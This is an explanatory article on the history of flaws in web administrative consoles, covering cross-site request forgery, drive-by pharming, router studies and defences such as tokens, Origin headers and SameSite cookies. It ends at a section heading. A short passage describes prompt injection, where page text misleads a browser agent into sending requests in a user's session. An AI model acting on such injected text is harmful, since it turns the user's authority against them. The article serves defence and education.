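# Vulnerabilities in web-exposed administrative consoles: what two decades taught, and what applies to AI agents

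## Administrative consoles and how they decide who may act

An administrative console is a web interface for configuring a device, a website or an account. Home routers have one, as do company firewalls, blogs and the accounts through which businesses rent servers. Anyone who controls the console controls what it configures. The same few flaws have recurred in these consoles since about 2001, and vendors, browser makers and governments have tried a series of defences. This history is now relevant to AI systems that operate web pages for their users, because those systems act through the same logins.

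Names for these pages vary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses "networked management interface" in the guidance for *BOD 23-02*, its 2023 directive to federal agencies. The term means an interface that people reach over a network and that exists only so that authorised users can administer a device, a group of devices or the network itself. The guidance lists "management interface", "admin interface" and "back end" interface as synonyms. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) uses "administrative web endpoint" and includes interfaces that other programs call and that have no web page.

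### Four families of console

The most familiar kind of administrative console is the home router's settings page. It sets the wireless password, controls which outside connections may enter the home network, and specifies the servers that translate site names into network addresses. An attacker who changes the last of these settings can try to steer every device in the house to their own server. *Top 10 2007-Cross Site Request Forgery* (2007), a guide from the web security non-profit OWASP, pointed out that some owners do not know the page exists.

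Network management interfaces are the administrative consoles for an organisation's equipment. CISA's list includes those for routers, switches, firewalls, load balancers and VPN concentrators (which staff use to connect from outside), and the separate controllers that manufacturers build into servers. Someone who controls a firewall's interface can open the network to outside traffic or create an account for later use. A server controller gives remote control of the whole machine over its own network connection, and CISA says nobody should be able to reach one directly from the public internet.

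A content management system is software for publishing a website without writing its code. Karl and colleagues cite an estimate that WordPress, the best known, manages over 40% of all websites. Administrators use the system's dashboard to manage articles and pictures. In four of the five popular systems that Karl and colleagues examined (WordPress, Joomla, Drupal and Grav), they can also add or edit program code, so anyone who controls the dashboard can run their own programs on the server. The fifth, Ghost, allows changes to the content but not to the code.

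Cloud consoles are web pages where a cloud provider's customers create and delete servers, read stored data, and issue passwords and keys to other people and programs. A cloud console is not tied to a single machine, and one administrator's login may give access to everything a company rents. Cluster managers such as Kubernetes, which start and stop programs across many machines, are similar.

An attacker who controls an administrative console often needs no further flaw to run arbitrary code, because most administrative operations, such as querying a database, uploading a file or scheduling a job, provide a way to do it. Karl and colleagues stress that the designers included this power deliberately. Developers built many of these applications for use inside one organisation's network or on a single computer, and most of them lack strong logins. With the move to cloud computing, administrators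 have had to reach more and more of them remotely.

### From a login to a changed setting

Suppose Maria runs the network of a small firm and wants to let a supplier connect to one of its servers. She opens the firewall's console in her browser and types her name and password, which the firewall checks against its records and accepts. But HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, treats each request separately, so nothing in her next request would show that it comes from the person who just logged in.

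The usual remedy is a cookie, a short piece of text that a server gives to a browser to store and send back. The firewall generates a random string, records that it belongs to Maria's login, and sends it to her browser as a cookie. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the published cookie standard, calls such a string a session identifier. From then on, the browser attaches the cookie to each request it sends to the firewall. A session is the period in which a site treats a browser's requests as coming from a logged-in user. Maria's session ends when she logs out or the firewall discards the string.

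Maria now finds the page of firewall rules, fills in the supplier's address and presses Save. Her browser sends a request with the new rule and the cookie. The firewall looks up the string in the cookie, finds that it belongs to an administrator's session, and adds the rule. Her browser sent her password only once, when she logged in, and the string now stands in for it. Anyone who copied the string could use it as she does, but only with that firewall and only while the session lasts.

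The firewall has checked that the request carries a valid session. It has no evidence that Maria pressed Save.

Permission that attaches to every request automatically, whoever caused the request, is called ambient authority. In *Cookies*, a draft revision of the cookie standard, Bingler, West and Wilander (2026) explain that this causes trouble because the address in a request designates the action, the cookie authorises it, and the two can come from different parties. Another site can trigger a request, for instance through a form, and the browser may attach the cookie even though that site has never seen its contents. A server that acts on such a request is a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses one party's authority for an action another party chose, without checking that the two belong together. The attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

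Besides cookies, OWASP listed several other credentials that reach a site without the user doing anything, including certificates, Windows login credentials and the network address a request comes from. Bingler and colleagues describe a design that avoids this ambient authority by putting a secret in the address of an action, so that whoever requests the action must already hold the permission for it. They warn that this is no panacea.

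### What the browser keeps apart

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme, host and port. The scheme is the protocol at the front of the address (HTTP, or its encrypted form HTTPS), the host is the name of the machine, and the port is a numbered channel on that machine. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so Maria's console over HTTPS and the same console over plain HTTP have different origins. Barth (2011) explains in *The Web Origin Concept* that if they shared one, an attacker on the network could tamper with the unencrypted page and use it to take over the encrypted one.

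The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts of one origin from reading pages of another. If Maria has the firewall's console open in one tab and a hostile site in the next, the hostile site's scripts cannot read her firewall rules. But as Barth explains, browsers generally let a page send information to another origin, even though they forbid it to read information from there. This difference matters greatly for consoles, because changing a setting takes only a request. The hostile page can make Maria's browser send that request without seeing the firewall's reply, and her cookie goes with it unless some other defence intervenes. Summaries of the policy often overstate its protection. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), for example, describes it as preventing content of one origin "from accessing or interacting with" content of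 another.

Browser makers let pages send requests to other origins because blocking them all would stop people from following links between origins, as Barth notes. Pages also routinely load images, scripts and style sheets from other origins. Browsers do limit the form these requests can take, and a site can opt in to letting other origins read its responses.

Cookies are older than the modern idea of an origin. Browsers treat different ports on the same host as separate origins, but a cookie for that host is available on all of its ports. A device that runs its console on one port and another service on a different port can therefore end up sharing the console's cookies with that service. Bingler and colleagues advise against running services that distrust each other on different ports of the same host if cookies hold anything sensitive.

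### Five questions about a request

Maria's new rule went through properly because several things held at once. Each of them can fail without the others.

- Who caused the request? Maria may have pressed Save, or another site may have used her browser.
- Where did the request come from? Some consoles apply fewer checks, or none, to requests from inside the local network.
- Who can reach the console? Exposure is the state of a console that anyone on the internet can reach. Without it, an attacker first has to get inside the network or act through Maria's browser.
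- Who can log in? A console may have no password, or still have the factory's. It may also contain an authentication bypass, a software flaw that lets someone use the console without logging in.
- Who installs fixes? After a vendor has repaired a flaw, the flaw remains in each device until someone or something updates it.

A console can confirm who is logged in without confirming that this person intended a given request. For example, a strong password does not stop a hostile site from sending a request through a session that an administrator has already opened.

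### Four measures that people confuse

Whether a defence worked depends on what one measures. Prevalence is how common a flaw is, for example the share of products that have it. Exposure is the number of consoles that anyone on the internet can reach. Exploitation is how often attackers use the flaw, and harm is the money, data or hours of service that victims lose as a result.

These can move in different directions. Take an invented manufacturer that sells 20 models of router, some of which share a flaw in the console:

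| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the flaw | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Consoles reachable from the internet | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Break-ins through the flaw | 400 | 1,200 |
| Victims' total losses | $2,000,000 | $600,000 |

Between the two years, the manufacturer repairs four models, which makes the flaw half as common. It also sells more routers with remote access switched on, so exposure grows. A criminal group automates the attack, and break-ins triple. The group only wants to relay its traffic through the routers, so each victim loses about $500, compared with about $5,000 in the earlier attacks. An advertisement saying the manufacturer had halved the flaw and a newspaper report that attacks had tripled would both be true.

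### CVE numbers and CISA's list of exploited flaws

Published figures on these measures rely heavily on two registers. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a unique identifier for one publicly known flaw, however many devices contain it. As CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains, an authorised body, such as a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, assigns the number. The non-profit MITRE then posts the record, which must include a description and at least one public reference.

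A count of CVEs tracks what people have found and reported. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities. The increase includes serious flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. These increases don't necessarily mean that software got much worse in a year.

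Karl and colleagues found that vulnerability databases also often omit consoles that work without a login. This class of problem is central to consoles, but vendors tend to regard it as a feature.

The second register is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which began in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. It held 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attempts against a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers. It does not count scanning for the flaw or a researcher's demonstration. An entry does not indicate how many victims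 there were, and a console that is open by design, with no CVE number, cannot appear in the catalog.

Counts of exploited flaws vary with who is counting. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average was about two-thirds higher. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, up from 224 the year before. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of flaws at a steady 1.4% or so, which would come to about 1,400 this year if that rate holds. The three totals cover different periods and use different definitions (CISA also adds old flaws when new evidence turns up), so they don't contradict each other. All three point to growth, though they don't measure harm.

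CISA has moved away from relying on the list alone. In a June 2026 directive, it told federal agencies to rank fixes by whether the asset is exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives (CISA, 2026). Abdullahi (2026) similarly argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams in general need data on exploitation, exposure and the effect on the business as well as a severity score.

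### Browser agents and prompt injection

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms for a user, often in the user's own sessions. ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with built-in agents. If Maria asked an agent to tidy her firewall rules, its requests would carry her cookie, and the firewall would treat them as hers.

Prompt injection is text in content that an AI system reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a web page and must not let the page's text trigger sensitive actions. If Maria's agent failed at this, the firewall would receive a request that came from her browser, in her session, but was caused by a stranger.

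## Cross-site request forgery: another site uses the administrator's session

Maria's firewall acts on any request that carries her cookie, no matter who chose it. Programmers had encountered the same problem before the web existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time to many customers.

Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, and Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in the system directory where it kept those statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed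 the request, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

Hardy pointed out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. The code was hard to patch. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users might have a good reason to send output there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's authority over the customer's files and Tymshare's over the system directory, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

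The episode meets the three conditions for a confused deputy: Tymshare gave the compiler authority, a customer chose the file, and nothing checked whether that authority was meant for that file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. With capabilities, nobody can direct the compiler to a file they have no right to use, as the customer in the story did with only the file's name.

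### The browser as deputy

A browser with a logged-in session meets the same three conditions: Maria's login provides the authority, a hostile page determines the request, and nothing checks whether she intended to send it.

Sitaker (2000) made this comparison in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq. He described a "confused-deputy problem" with two halves. Browsers submit forms when untrusted pages trigger them, and servers trust whatever a logged-in browser submits. By that account, the browser and the firewall are both deputies, and each half of the problem has its own possible fix. The browser could withhold the cookie when another site causes the request, or the firewall could require evidence that its own page produced the request.

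Sitaker thought the ultimate solution was probably Hardy's, in which the address of an action serves as the permission to perform it, as in the design that Bingler and colleagues describe. But he saw that web addresses leak too easily to serve as secrets, because proxies and server logs record them and browsers pass them on to the next site a person visits.

### How web developers found the flaw, and neglected it

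Sitaker was responding to a warning from the developers of Zope, a web application server administered through web pages. Zope's *ClientSideTrojan* describes an administrator who logs in to a server's console and later, in the same browser, opens a page that someone recommended by email. The page makes the browser send the console a command that deletes the company's main website. The developers had confirmed the attack in tests with Netscape's server software and some webmail services.

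They thought the problem was that the web could establish who someone was and what that person could do, but had no way of "verifying intent". Browsers of the time warned people before submitting a form, but also offered to turn the warning off, and the page's author admitted to having done so.

Corbet (2000), in *The trouble with redirects*, explained the discovery to a wider readership and imagined a page that makes its visitors' brokerage accounts buy a particular share. Huseby (2004), in the mailing-list reply *Re*, credited Jim Fulton of the Zope community with the first description Huseby knew of. The flaw was already known by September 2001, but Hathaway (2001), in *Vulnerability*, told fellow Zope developers that month that it remained open "because it's not well understood".

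The name "cross-site request forgery" dates from June 2001. Someone had warned on Bugtraq about forums that let users insert images, because a browser trying to load an "image" could end up carrying out a command instead. Peter Watkins, writing as Peter W (2001), replied in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that images were only a small part of the problem. He observed that many web applications checked only whether a request came with a valid login and contained all the necessary details. He wanted them to check also whether the user had used the application's own form. Filtering images out of one forum would do little, because an attacker could place the same forged request on any page or in an email. The request could also reach servers behind a company's firewall, because the victim's browser was already inside.

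Three years later Thomas Schreiber, a German security consultant, found the flaw so often in his clients' applications that he began to look for it elsewhere. Schreiber (2004), in *Whitepaper "SESSION RIDING"*, reports finding it in many of the products he examined, including administration tools for databases and servers and the browser-based consoles of hardware devices. He preferred the name "session riding" because it describes the attack. He also judged it the most widespread flaw in web applications after script injection, though his announcement gives no counts to support that ranking. He complained that OWASP's list of the ten most important web flaws left it out, and OWASP included it in the 2007 edition.

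The best-known demonstrations came from Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. They surveyed about ten popular websites and found serious flaws in four:

- At the bank ING Direct, an attacker could open an account in a customer's name and transfer the customer's money out. The encrypted connection made no difference, because the customer's own browser sent the requests.
- At the discussion site MetaFilter, an attacker could change a member's email address, ask for the "lost" password and take over the account.
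- At YouTube, an attacker could perform nearly any action that a user could.
- At the New York Times, any site could learn a logged-in reader's email address.

All four sites fixed the flaws. MetaFilter took two days. Zeller and Felten notified the New York Times in September 2007, and it had a fix in place by October 2008. Three of the four attacks failed in Internet Explorer, which they link to how that browser handled cookies.

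The researchers demonstrated these flaws but did not report that criminals had used any of them. The demonstrations showed that well-funded sites, including a bank, had missed the problem. Zeller and Felten suspected that developers either didn't know about it or thought their defences against script injection covered it. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and found 72 papers on script injection and four on CSRF.

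They explain that the attack works because sites "authenticate the web browser, not the user", and add that it is typically as powerful as the user whose browser it uses. An attacker gets an email address by targeting a newspaper reader, but control of the whole device by targeting its administrator.

### Drive-by pharming

*Drive-By Pharming* (Stamm, Ramzan and Jakobsson, 2007) described a web page that, when someone in the house opens it, changes the home router's name-server setting, which controls where site names lead.

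The page's scripts use the visitor's browser to find the router and identify the model. The page then makes the browser send the router a request with the factory password and a new name-server address. Most routers block configuration from the internet side, but this request comes from a computer inside the home. The researchers changed the name-server setting on a D-Link router and built similar demonstrations for a Linksys and a Netgear. They also replaced the D-Link's software.

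The attack needs a browser that runs JavaScript and a router that still has its factory password. Unlike the attack on Maria, it does not need an open session, because the page supplies the login and uses the browser to reach the router from inside the home network. A good password would have stopped this attack, but it would not stop an attack that uses an open session.

Stamm and colleagues estimated that 47.5% of home users were potentially susceptible. They multiplied two figures, the 50% of home users who had a default password or none and the 95% who allowed JavaScript:

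0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475

The first figure came from an informal survey. The multiplication also treats the two habits as independent, and it does not account for whether an attacker's page could recognise and reconfigure each model of router. The product roughly estimates how many people had both weaknesses, not how many were attacked.

The victim would probably notice nothing. The malicious page can look ordinary, the router keeps working, and the browser's address bar shows the bank's correct name above the impostor's page. On an encrypted connection, however, the browser should display a warning because the impostor lacks the bank's certificate. An attacker could also divert requests for security updates, leaving computers in the house exposed to flaws that vendors have already fixed.

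### What researchers found in routers

In 2013 the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators examined 13 routers for homes and small offices. CIO's *Popular home routers contain critical security vulnerabilities* reported that all of them ran their makers' latest software in its default configuration. Independent Security Evaluators' *Vulnerability Catalog* (2013) lists CSRF for 11 of the 13. The firm could take over 11 of the routers from the internet, and nine of those takeovers required an administrator with an active session.

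The need for a logged-in administrator limits the attack, because few people stay logged in to their router all day. When the firm later ran a router-hacking contest, it had to build a program to stand in for that user. Thompson's *Our Link-Clicking CSRF Victim Robot* describes how the program stayed logged in to the contest's routers, reloaded their pages every five minutes so that the sessions would not expire, and opened any link the contestants submitted. According to Thompson, a forged request could change a router's password, switch on remote administration or open a path through the router into the home network.

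Independent Security Evaluators advised manufacturers to put an unpredictable token in every form and to check which page a request came from. It told owners not to stay logged in. In *Exploiting SOHO Routers Services*, a follow-up on ten routers, the firm added that owners should log out, restart the router and clear the browser's cookies after each administrative task, but conceded that the average user could do little to fully mitigate the attacks. Even logging out can be difficult, because many routers use HTTP basic authentication, in which the browser remembers the password and sends it with each request. Zope had noted in its discussion of countermeasures that this method gives users no ordinary way to log out except by restarting the browser.

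*Owning Your Home Network* (Niemietz and Schwenk, 2015) reported on ten routers from ten manufacturers, chosen by popularity on Amazon's German site. Six used basic authentication, and the researchers could not make a victim's browser log in to these with the factory password, so an attacker would need a victim who was already logged in. The other four had an ordinary login form, and the 2007 method still worked on them if the owner had kept the factory settings.

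Their main subject was clickjacking, in which an attacker loads the real console invisibly over a decoy page, so that a victim who tries to click on the decoy clicks on the console instead. All ten routers were vulnerable to it. In one demonstration, the decoy was a game about sorting pictures of kittens, and three drags and a click gave the attacker remote access to the router without alerting its owner. Eight of the ten routers also allowed script injection.

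In 2015, Niemietz and Schwenk recommended a random factory password for each device, strict checks on form input, properly certified encryption, and an HTTP header that stops other sites from displaying the console inside their pages. All four measures were already known, and Microsoft had introduced the header in 2008.

The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, tested another 13 routers in 2014 and 2015. Seven were vulnerable to CSRF, according to *Systemic Vulnerabilities in Customer-Premises Equipment (CPE) Routers* (Land, 2017). All seven also had common factory logins, so an attacker might not need an administrator to be logged in.

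| Study | Routers | Open to CSRF | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Security Evaluators | 13 | 11 | Most takeovers from the internet needed an active session |
| Niemietz and Schwenk | 10 | No separate count | 10 open to clickjacking, 8 to script injection |
| Land | 13 | 7 | 11 had factory logins shared between devices |

The fall from 11 to seven does not show that routers improved, because the samples are small, the models differ, and the researchers looked for different things. But the studies each found that the flaw was common in products on sale more than a decade after Watkins named it.

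### Attacks on routers, 2012 to 2016

Attackers broke into routers on a large scale in these years, but mostly by simpler means than cross-site request forgery. Land gives a timeline of incidents and disclosures from 2012 to 2016, which he calls far from exhaustive. The largest break-in with a known count is the Carna botnet of 2012, a network of about 420,000 hijacked routers. Its operator used telnet, an old text-based method of remote login, to log in to devices with blank or well-known passwords. Like Carna, the Mirai malware of 2016 didn't need anyone's browser. It spread through default passwords on routers and other connected devices, and was used in some of the heaviest floods of junk traffic recorded up to then.

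One timeline entry is explicitly about CSRF. In May 2015 a researcher described an exploit kit, a ready-made package of attack software, dedicated to changing routers' settings with forged requests. By then, criminals had turned the idea of drive-by pharming into a product.

An entry from February 2015 is harder to classify from its title, which mentions only spam and default passwords. It refers to a report by the journalist Brian Krebs on emails disguised as bills from the recipients' internet provider and sent mainly to Brazilian users. The link in the emails opened a page that made the reader's browser send forged requests to the reader's router, with a list of factory passwords, to change the name-server setting. The campaign combined CSRF with default passwords, as Stamm and colleagues had described eight years earlier.

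Several other entries include no method, so they shouldn't be counted for either side. CSRF may also go unrecognised more often than a direct break-in, because a forged request reaches the router from a computer inside the home and would look in a log much like the owner changing a setting. Still, the cases with a known method suggest that attackers who could reach a device directly and guess its password had little reason to wait for its owner to open a web page.

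### Telling CSRF from its neighbours

Attackers often combine CSRF with other methods, and news reports tend to confuse them. The methods differ in who sends the request that carries out the attack and from which page.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CSRF | Makes the victim's browser send a request | Another site's page, in the victim's browser |
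| Script injection | Gets their own code to run inside the console's pages | The console's own page, in the victim's browser |
| Clickjacking | Hides the console so that the victim operates it unknowingly | The console's own page, in the victim's browser |
| Phishing | Lures the victim to a fake page that asks for a password | No request to the console until the attacker uses the password |
| Password theft | Logs in with a stolen or guessed password | The attacker's own computer |

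People most often confuse CSRF with script injection, usually known as cross-site scripting or XSS. An attacker who injects a script can read the console's pages as well as send requests from them. A CSRF attacker can only send requests, because the same-origin policy stops the attacker from reading the console's replies. Zeller and Felten point out that a site that allows script injection is also open to CSRF, since the injected script can do whatever the site's own pages can. But a site with perfect protection against script injection is most likely still open to CSRF, because the attacker's code can sit on a different site. Attackers can also combine the two flaws, as Niemietz and Schwenk did when they used forged requests to plant scripts in the console of a Belkin router.

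Clickjacking defeats anti-forgery tokens, which stop CSRF. The token, a secret value that the consultancy recommended for each form, shows that a request came from the console's own page. In clickjacking, the victim submits the request from that page, possibly without knowing what they are clicking on, so the request carries a valid token. Niemietz and Schwenk say that they could change every router setting this way even where tokens were present.

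Someone who steals Maria's password, through phishing or otherwise, can log in from anywhere until she changes it. A CSRF attacker never learns the password and needs her browser for each new request, so changing it does little against CSRF unless the forged request relied on a factory password. Drive-by pharming can combine CSRF with password theft, as the attacker uses CSRF to change the router's settings and then collects passwords on the fake sites to which the router leads. Victims of ordinary phishing follow a lure to the wrong address, but after a change to the router, they can type the right address and still reach a fake site.

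### A hard case in the cloud

*All Your Clouds Are Belong to Us*, by Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues (2011), is harder to classify. Somorovsky's team studied the control interfaces of Amazon's cloud and of Eucalyptus, software that lets an organisation run its own cloud, and showed that an attacker could take control of a customer's resources through them. Niemietz and Schwenk cite the paper as evidence that weaknesses in administrative interfaces extend well beyond routers.

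Their two methods were script injection and signature wrapping. Signature wrapping attacks the interface that customers' programs use to send commands to the cloud. Each command carried a digital signature to show that it came from the customer and had not been altered. The researchers found that an attacker with one signed message could rearrange it and add a new command. One part of the cloud's software then verified the customer's original command, while another part executed the attacker's.

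This is a confused deputy by Hardy's definition. The customer supplied the authority, the attacker chose the action, and the software did not check that the command it executed was the signed one. But it isn't CSRF, because no website made anyone's browser send a request. There may have been no browser or session at all, so a customer could have logged out of every console and still been at risk. Only the cloud's developers could fix this, by making the software execute exactly the command whose signature it had verified.

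## Tokens, headers and cookie rules against forged requests

As Sitaker saw in 2000, either the server or the browser can stop a forged request. Until 2020, website developers relied mainly on the server, which required something that another site's page could not supply. Google then made Chrome withhold login cookies from most cross-site requests by default.

The defences are easiest to compare on a single settings change. Suppose the firewall receives two requests to let a new address through, both carrying Maria's cookie. Maria sends one by pressing Save on the console's own page, and a hostile page in another tab makes her browser send the other.

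### Secret form tokens

When Maria opens the page of firewall rules, the firewall places a secret value, the anti-forgery token, in a hidden field of the form. When she presses Save, her browser sends the token with the new rule, and the firewall checks that the token belongs to her session. The same-origin policy keeps the hostile page from reading the token, so the forged request lacks it and the firewall rejects the request.

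A token shows only which page a request came from, so it does not help when text on another page misleads an AI agent into filling in the console's real form.

Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, called tokens the most popular defence of the time and compared four ways to choose them:

- The token can be the session identifier itself. This is simple, but anyone who emails a saved copy of the page also gives away their session.
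- The server can store a random value in a separate cookie and check that the form contains the same value. This fails if an attacker controls the network connection, because such an attacker can replace the cookie.
- The server can keep a table of which token belongs to which session. A busy site then has to maintain a very large table.
- The server can calculate the token from the session identifier.

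The calculation in the last design is

token = HMAC(k, s)

where s is the session identifier, k is a key that only the site's servers hold, and HMAC is a standard function that scrambles a message with a key. The server repeats the calculation for each request and compares the results, so it needs no table. Someone who learns the token cannot work back to s. Ruby on Rails, a popular framework (a ready-made foundation for building websites), used this design.

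Barth and colleagues thought that a site with enough engineers could make the HMAC design work, but they found many faulty implementations, including in tools meant to add tokens automatically. One of these, NoForge, put tokens into every link on a page, including links to other sites, which revealed the secret tokens to those sites. It also missed forms created by scripts in the browser, as on Gmail and Flickr.

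Developers often left login forms without a token, because before login there is no session to tie it to. This allows login CSRF, in which a hostile site logs the visitor in to the attacker's account. If the account is with a search engine, the visitor's later searches appear in the attacker's search history. Yahoo, PayPal and Google had this flaw in 2008.

### Headers that identify the page behind a request

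Browsers can also use headers, which are lines of information sent with each request, to report which page caused the request. A page cannot freely rewrite the headers described here.

The oldest is the Referer header (misspelled in the standard), which gives the full address of the page that sent the request. Maria's own request would show the address of the firewall's rules page, and the forged one would show the hostile site's. The firewall could accept the first and reject the second without storing any secret.

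A site that checks the header must also decide how to handle requests that lack it. A lenient site accepts them, which makes the check useless because an attacker can make the browser omit the header. A strict site rejects them, which also blocks legitimate users whose browser or network removes the header.

To find out how many users that would be, Barth and colleagues bought advertisements on two networks in April 2008. Each time an advertisement appeared, it made the browser send a series of test requests to the researchers' servers. Over 283,945 appearances, the header was missing for roughly 3–11% of users over plain HTTP, but for only 0.05–0.22% over encrypted HTTPS. This gap suggested that equipment between the browser and the site was removing the header, since such equipment can strip headers from plain traffic but usually cannot alter encrypted traffic. The researchers saw more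 stripping on requests between different sites than within one site, which suggested that the motive was privacy. A full address can reveal a search query or the name of a confidential page on a company's internal network.

They concluded that strict checking was already practical over HTTPS. For the longer term, they proposed a new header, Origin, which would contain only the page's origin. Maria's request would identify the firewall's console and the forged request would identify the hostile site, but neither would reveal which page she was reading. A browser that could not determine the origin would send "null", so a server could distinguish it from an old browser that did not support the header. The change took eight lines of code in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and a server could enforce the check with three lines of firewall rules. Browsers later adopted the header.

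An Origin check relies on sites never changing anything in response to a GET request, the method browsers use to fetch pages and follow links. Barth and colleagues wanted browsers to send Origin only with POST requests, the method used to submit most forms, so that following a link would reveal nothing. Many sites still make changes in response to GET requests, which weakens the cookie defence as well.

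Barth and colleagues also examined having a site's own scripts attach a custom header to each request. Browsers don't let a page send such a header to another site unless that site allows it, so its presence is enough to show that a request isn't forged. The header arrived intact 99.90–99.99% of the time. But a site that relies on it has to use scripts instead of ordinary forms for every request that makes a change.

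Fetch Metadata is a newer set of headers in which the browser describes the request. The most useful one, Sec-Fetch-Site, shows whether the request came from the same origin, the same site, a different site, or directly from the user, for example through a bookmark. Maria's request would carry the label "same-origin" and the forged one "cross-site". Other headers in the set describe how the browser will use the reply, for example to show an image or open a page. The server can use these headers without knowing its own public address, and one rule at the front of the console can cover every page. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), an analysis of these headers, refers to ready-made checks for WordPress and the Java framework Struts.

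Browsers send Fetch Metadata headers only over connections they treat as secure, which generally means HTTPS. A home router that serves its console over plain HTTP does not receive them, so it must rely on tokens or the Origin header.

### SameSite cookies

SameSite is an attribute that a server sets on a cookie to tell the browser when to withhold it from requests that other sites cause. *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022) traces the idea of withholding cookies this way to Request Rodeo, an earlier tool from 2006. It sat between the browser and the web and removed cookies from suspicious requests, but few people were likely to install it.

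The attribute has three settings:

| Setting | Maria presses Save in the console | Maria follows a link to the console from another site | A hostile page submits a form to the console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Browser sends the cookie | Browser withholds it | Browser withholds it |
| Lax | Browser sends the cookie | Browser sends it | Browser withholds it |
| None | Browser sends the cookie | Browser sends it | Browser sends it |

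With Strict or Lax, the forged rule change still reaches the firewall, but without the cookie. The firewall therefore treats the request as unauthenticated and asks for a login. The hostile page can't supply the cookie because it doesn't have a copy.

With Strict, Maria appears to be logged out when she opens a link to a console page from her webmail. Lax avoids this by allowing the cookie when she follows an ordinary link to the console, but it does not protect any action that a site performs in response to a GET request.

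A "site" in this sense is broader than an origin. It usually covers a registered domain and everything under it, so a hostile page on another machine within the same company domain would count as the same site.

### From each developer's job to the browser's default

In 2001 Watkins asked individual developers to check where requests came from, but developers who had never heard of the problem did nothing. Frameworks such as Rails helped because one team could write the token code correctly for thousands of sites, though developers still had to use the framework's forms and leave the protection on. Older sites, and devices whose makers had written their own web server, did not benefit.

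SameSite at first had the same limitation. Chrome supported it from April 2016, but only for cookies whose developers had asked for it. The change that mattered was the decision to treat a cookie without any setting as Lax. Khodayari and Pellegrino describe the preparations, and Compagna, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, give the exact dates:

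| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Chrome begins to warn developers about cookies with no SameSite setting |
| 17 February 2020 | Google starts to apply Lax by default, for a small share of users |
| 3 April 2020 | Google halts the rollout and then restores the old behaviour, because of the Covid-19 pandemic |
| 14 July 2020 | The rollout restarts |
| 11 August 2020 | It reaches all the users Google had targeted |
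| 9 October 2020 | Microsoft's Edge, which uses the same underlying code, adopts the default |

Google paused because the new rule could break sites at a time when people depended on them and developers had other worries.

Compagna and colleagues measured how many sites relied on the default. In April and May 2020, during the pause, they logged in to 6,180 sites with shared passwords from a public website and examined the cookies that kept them logged in. On 92.3% of the sites, these cookies had no SameSite setting. Another 4.2% of sites protected all of them, and 1.9% explicitly turned the protection off. SameSite had been available for voluntary use for four years, but very few developers had adopted it for the cookies that matter most.

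The researchers then asked what share of sensitive requests the default could protect. From two collections covering 74 websites, they took 991 requests that changed something in a logged-in account. About 86% were of a kind that Lax covers. For a user whose browser applies Lax by default, only the sites that have switched it off need subtracting:

0.86 × (1 − 0.019) ≈ 0.84

For a user of any other browser, the sites that ignore SameSite offer no protection either:

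0.86 × (1 − 0.019 − 0.923) ≈ 0.05

The default therefore raised the protected share from about 5% to about 84%. Compagna and colleagues estimated that 51.6% of users had a browser with this default in 2021. If requests are spread evenly across users, about 46% of all sensitive requests were protected. This estimate assumes that the small collection of requests and the 6,180 sites both resemble the web as a whole, although the shared passwords didn't cover banks or paid services. Even so, these problems can't explain a gap as wide as that between 5% and 84%.

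Firefox and Safari made up much of the rest. When Khodayari and Pellegrino tested 14 browsers in early 2021, both still sent such cookies with every request. None of the 14 followed the draft standard in every case.

### What the new default broke and what it missed

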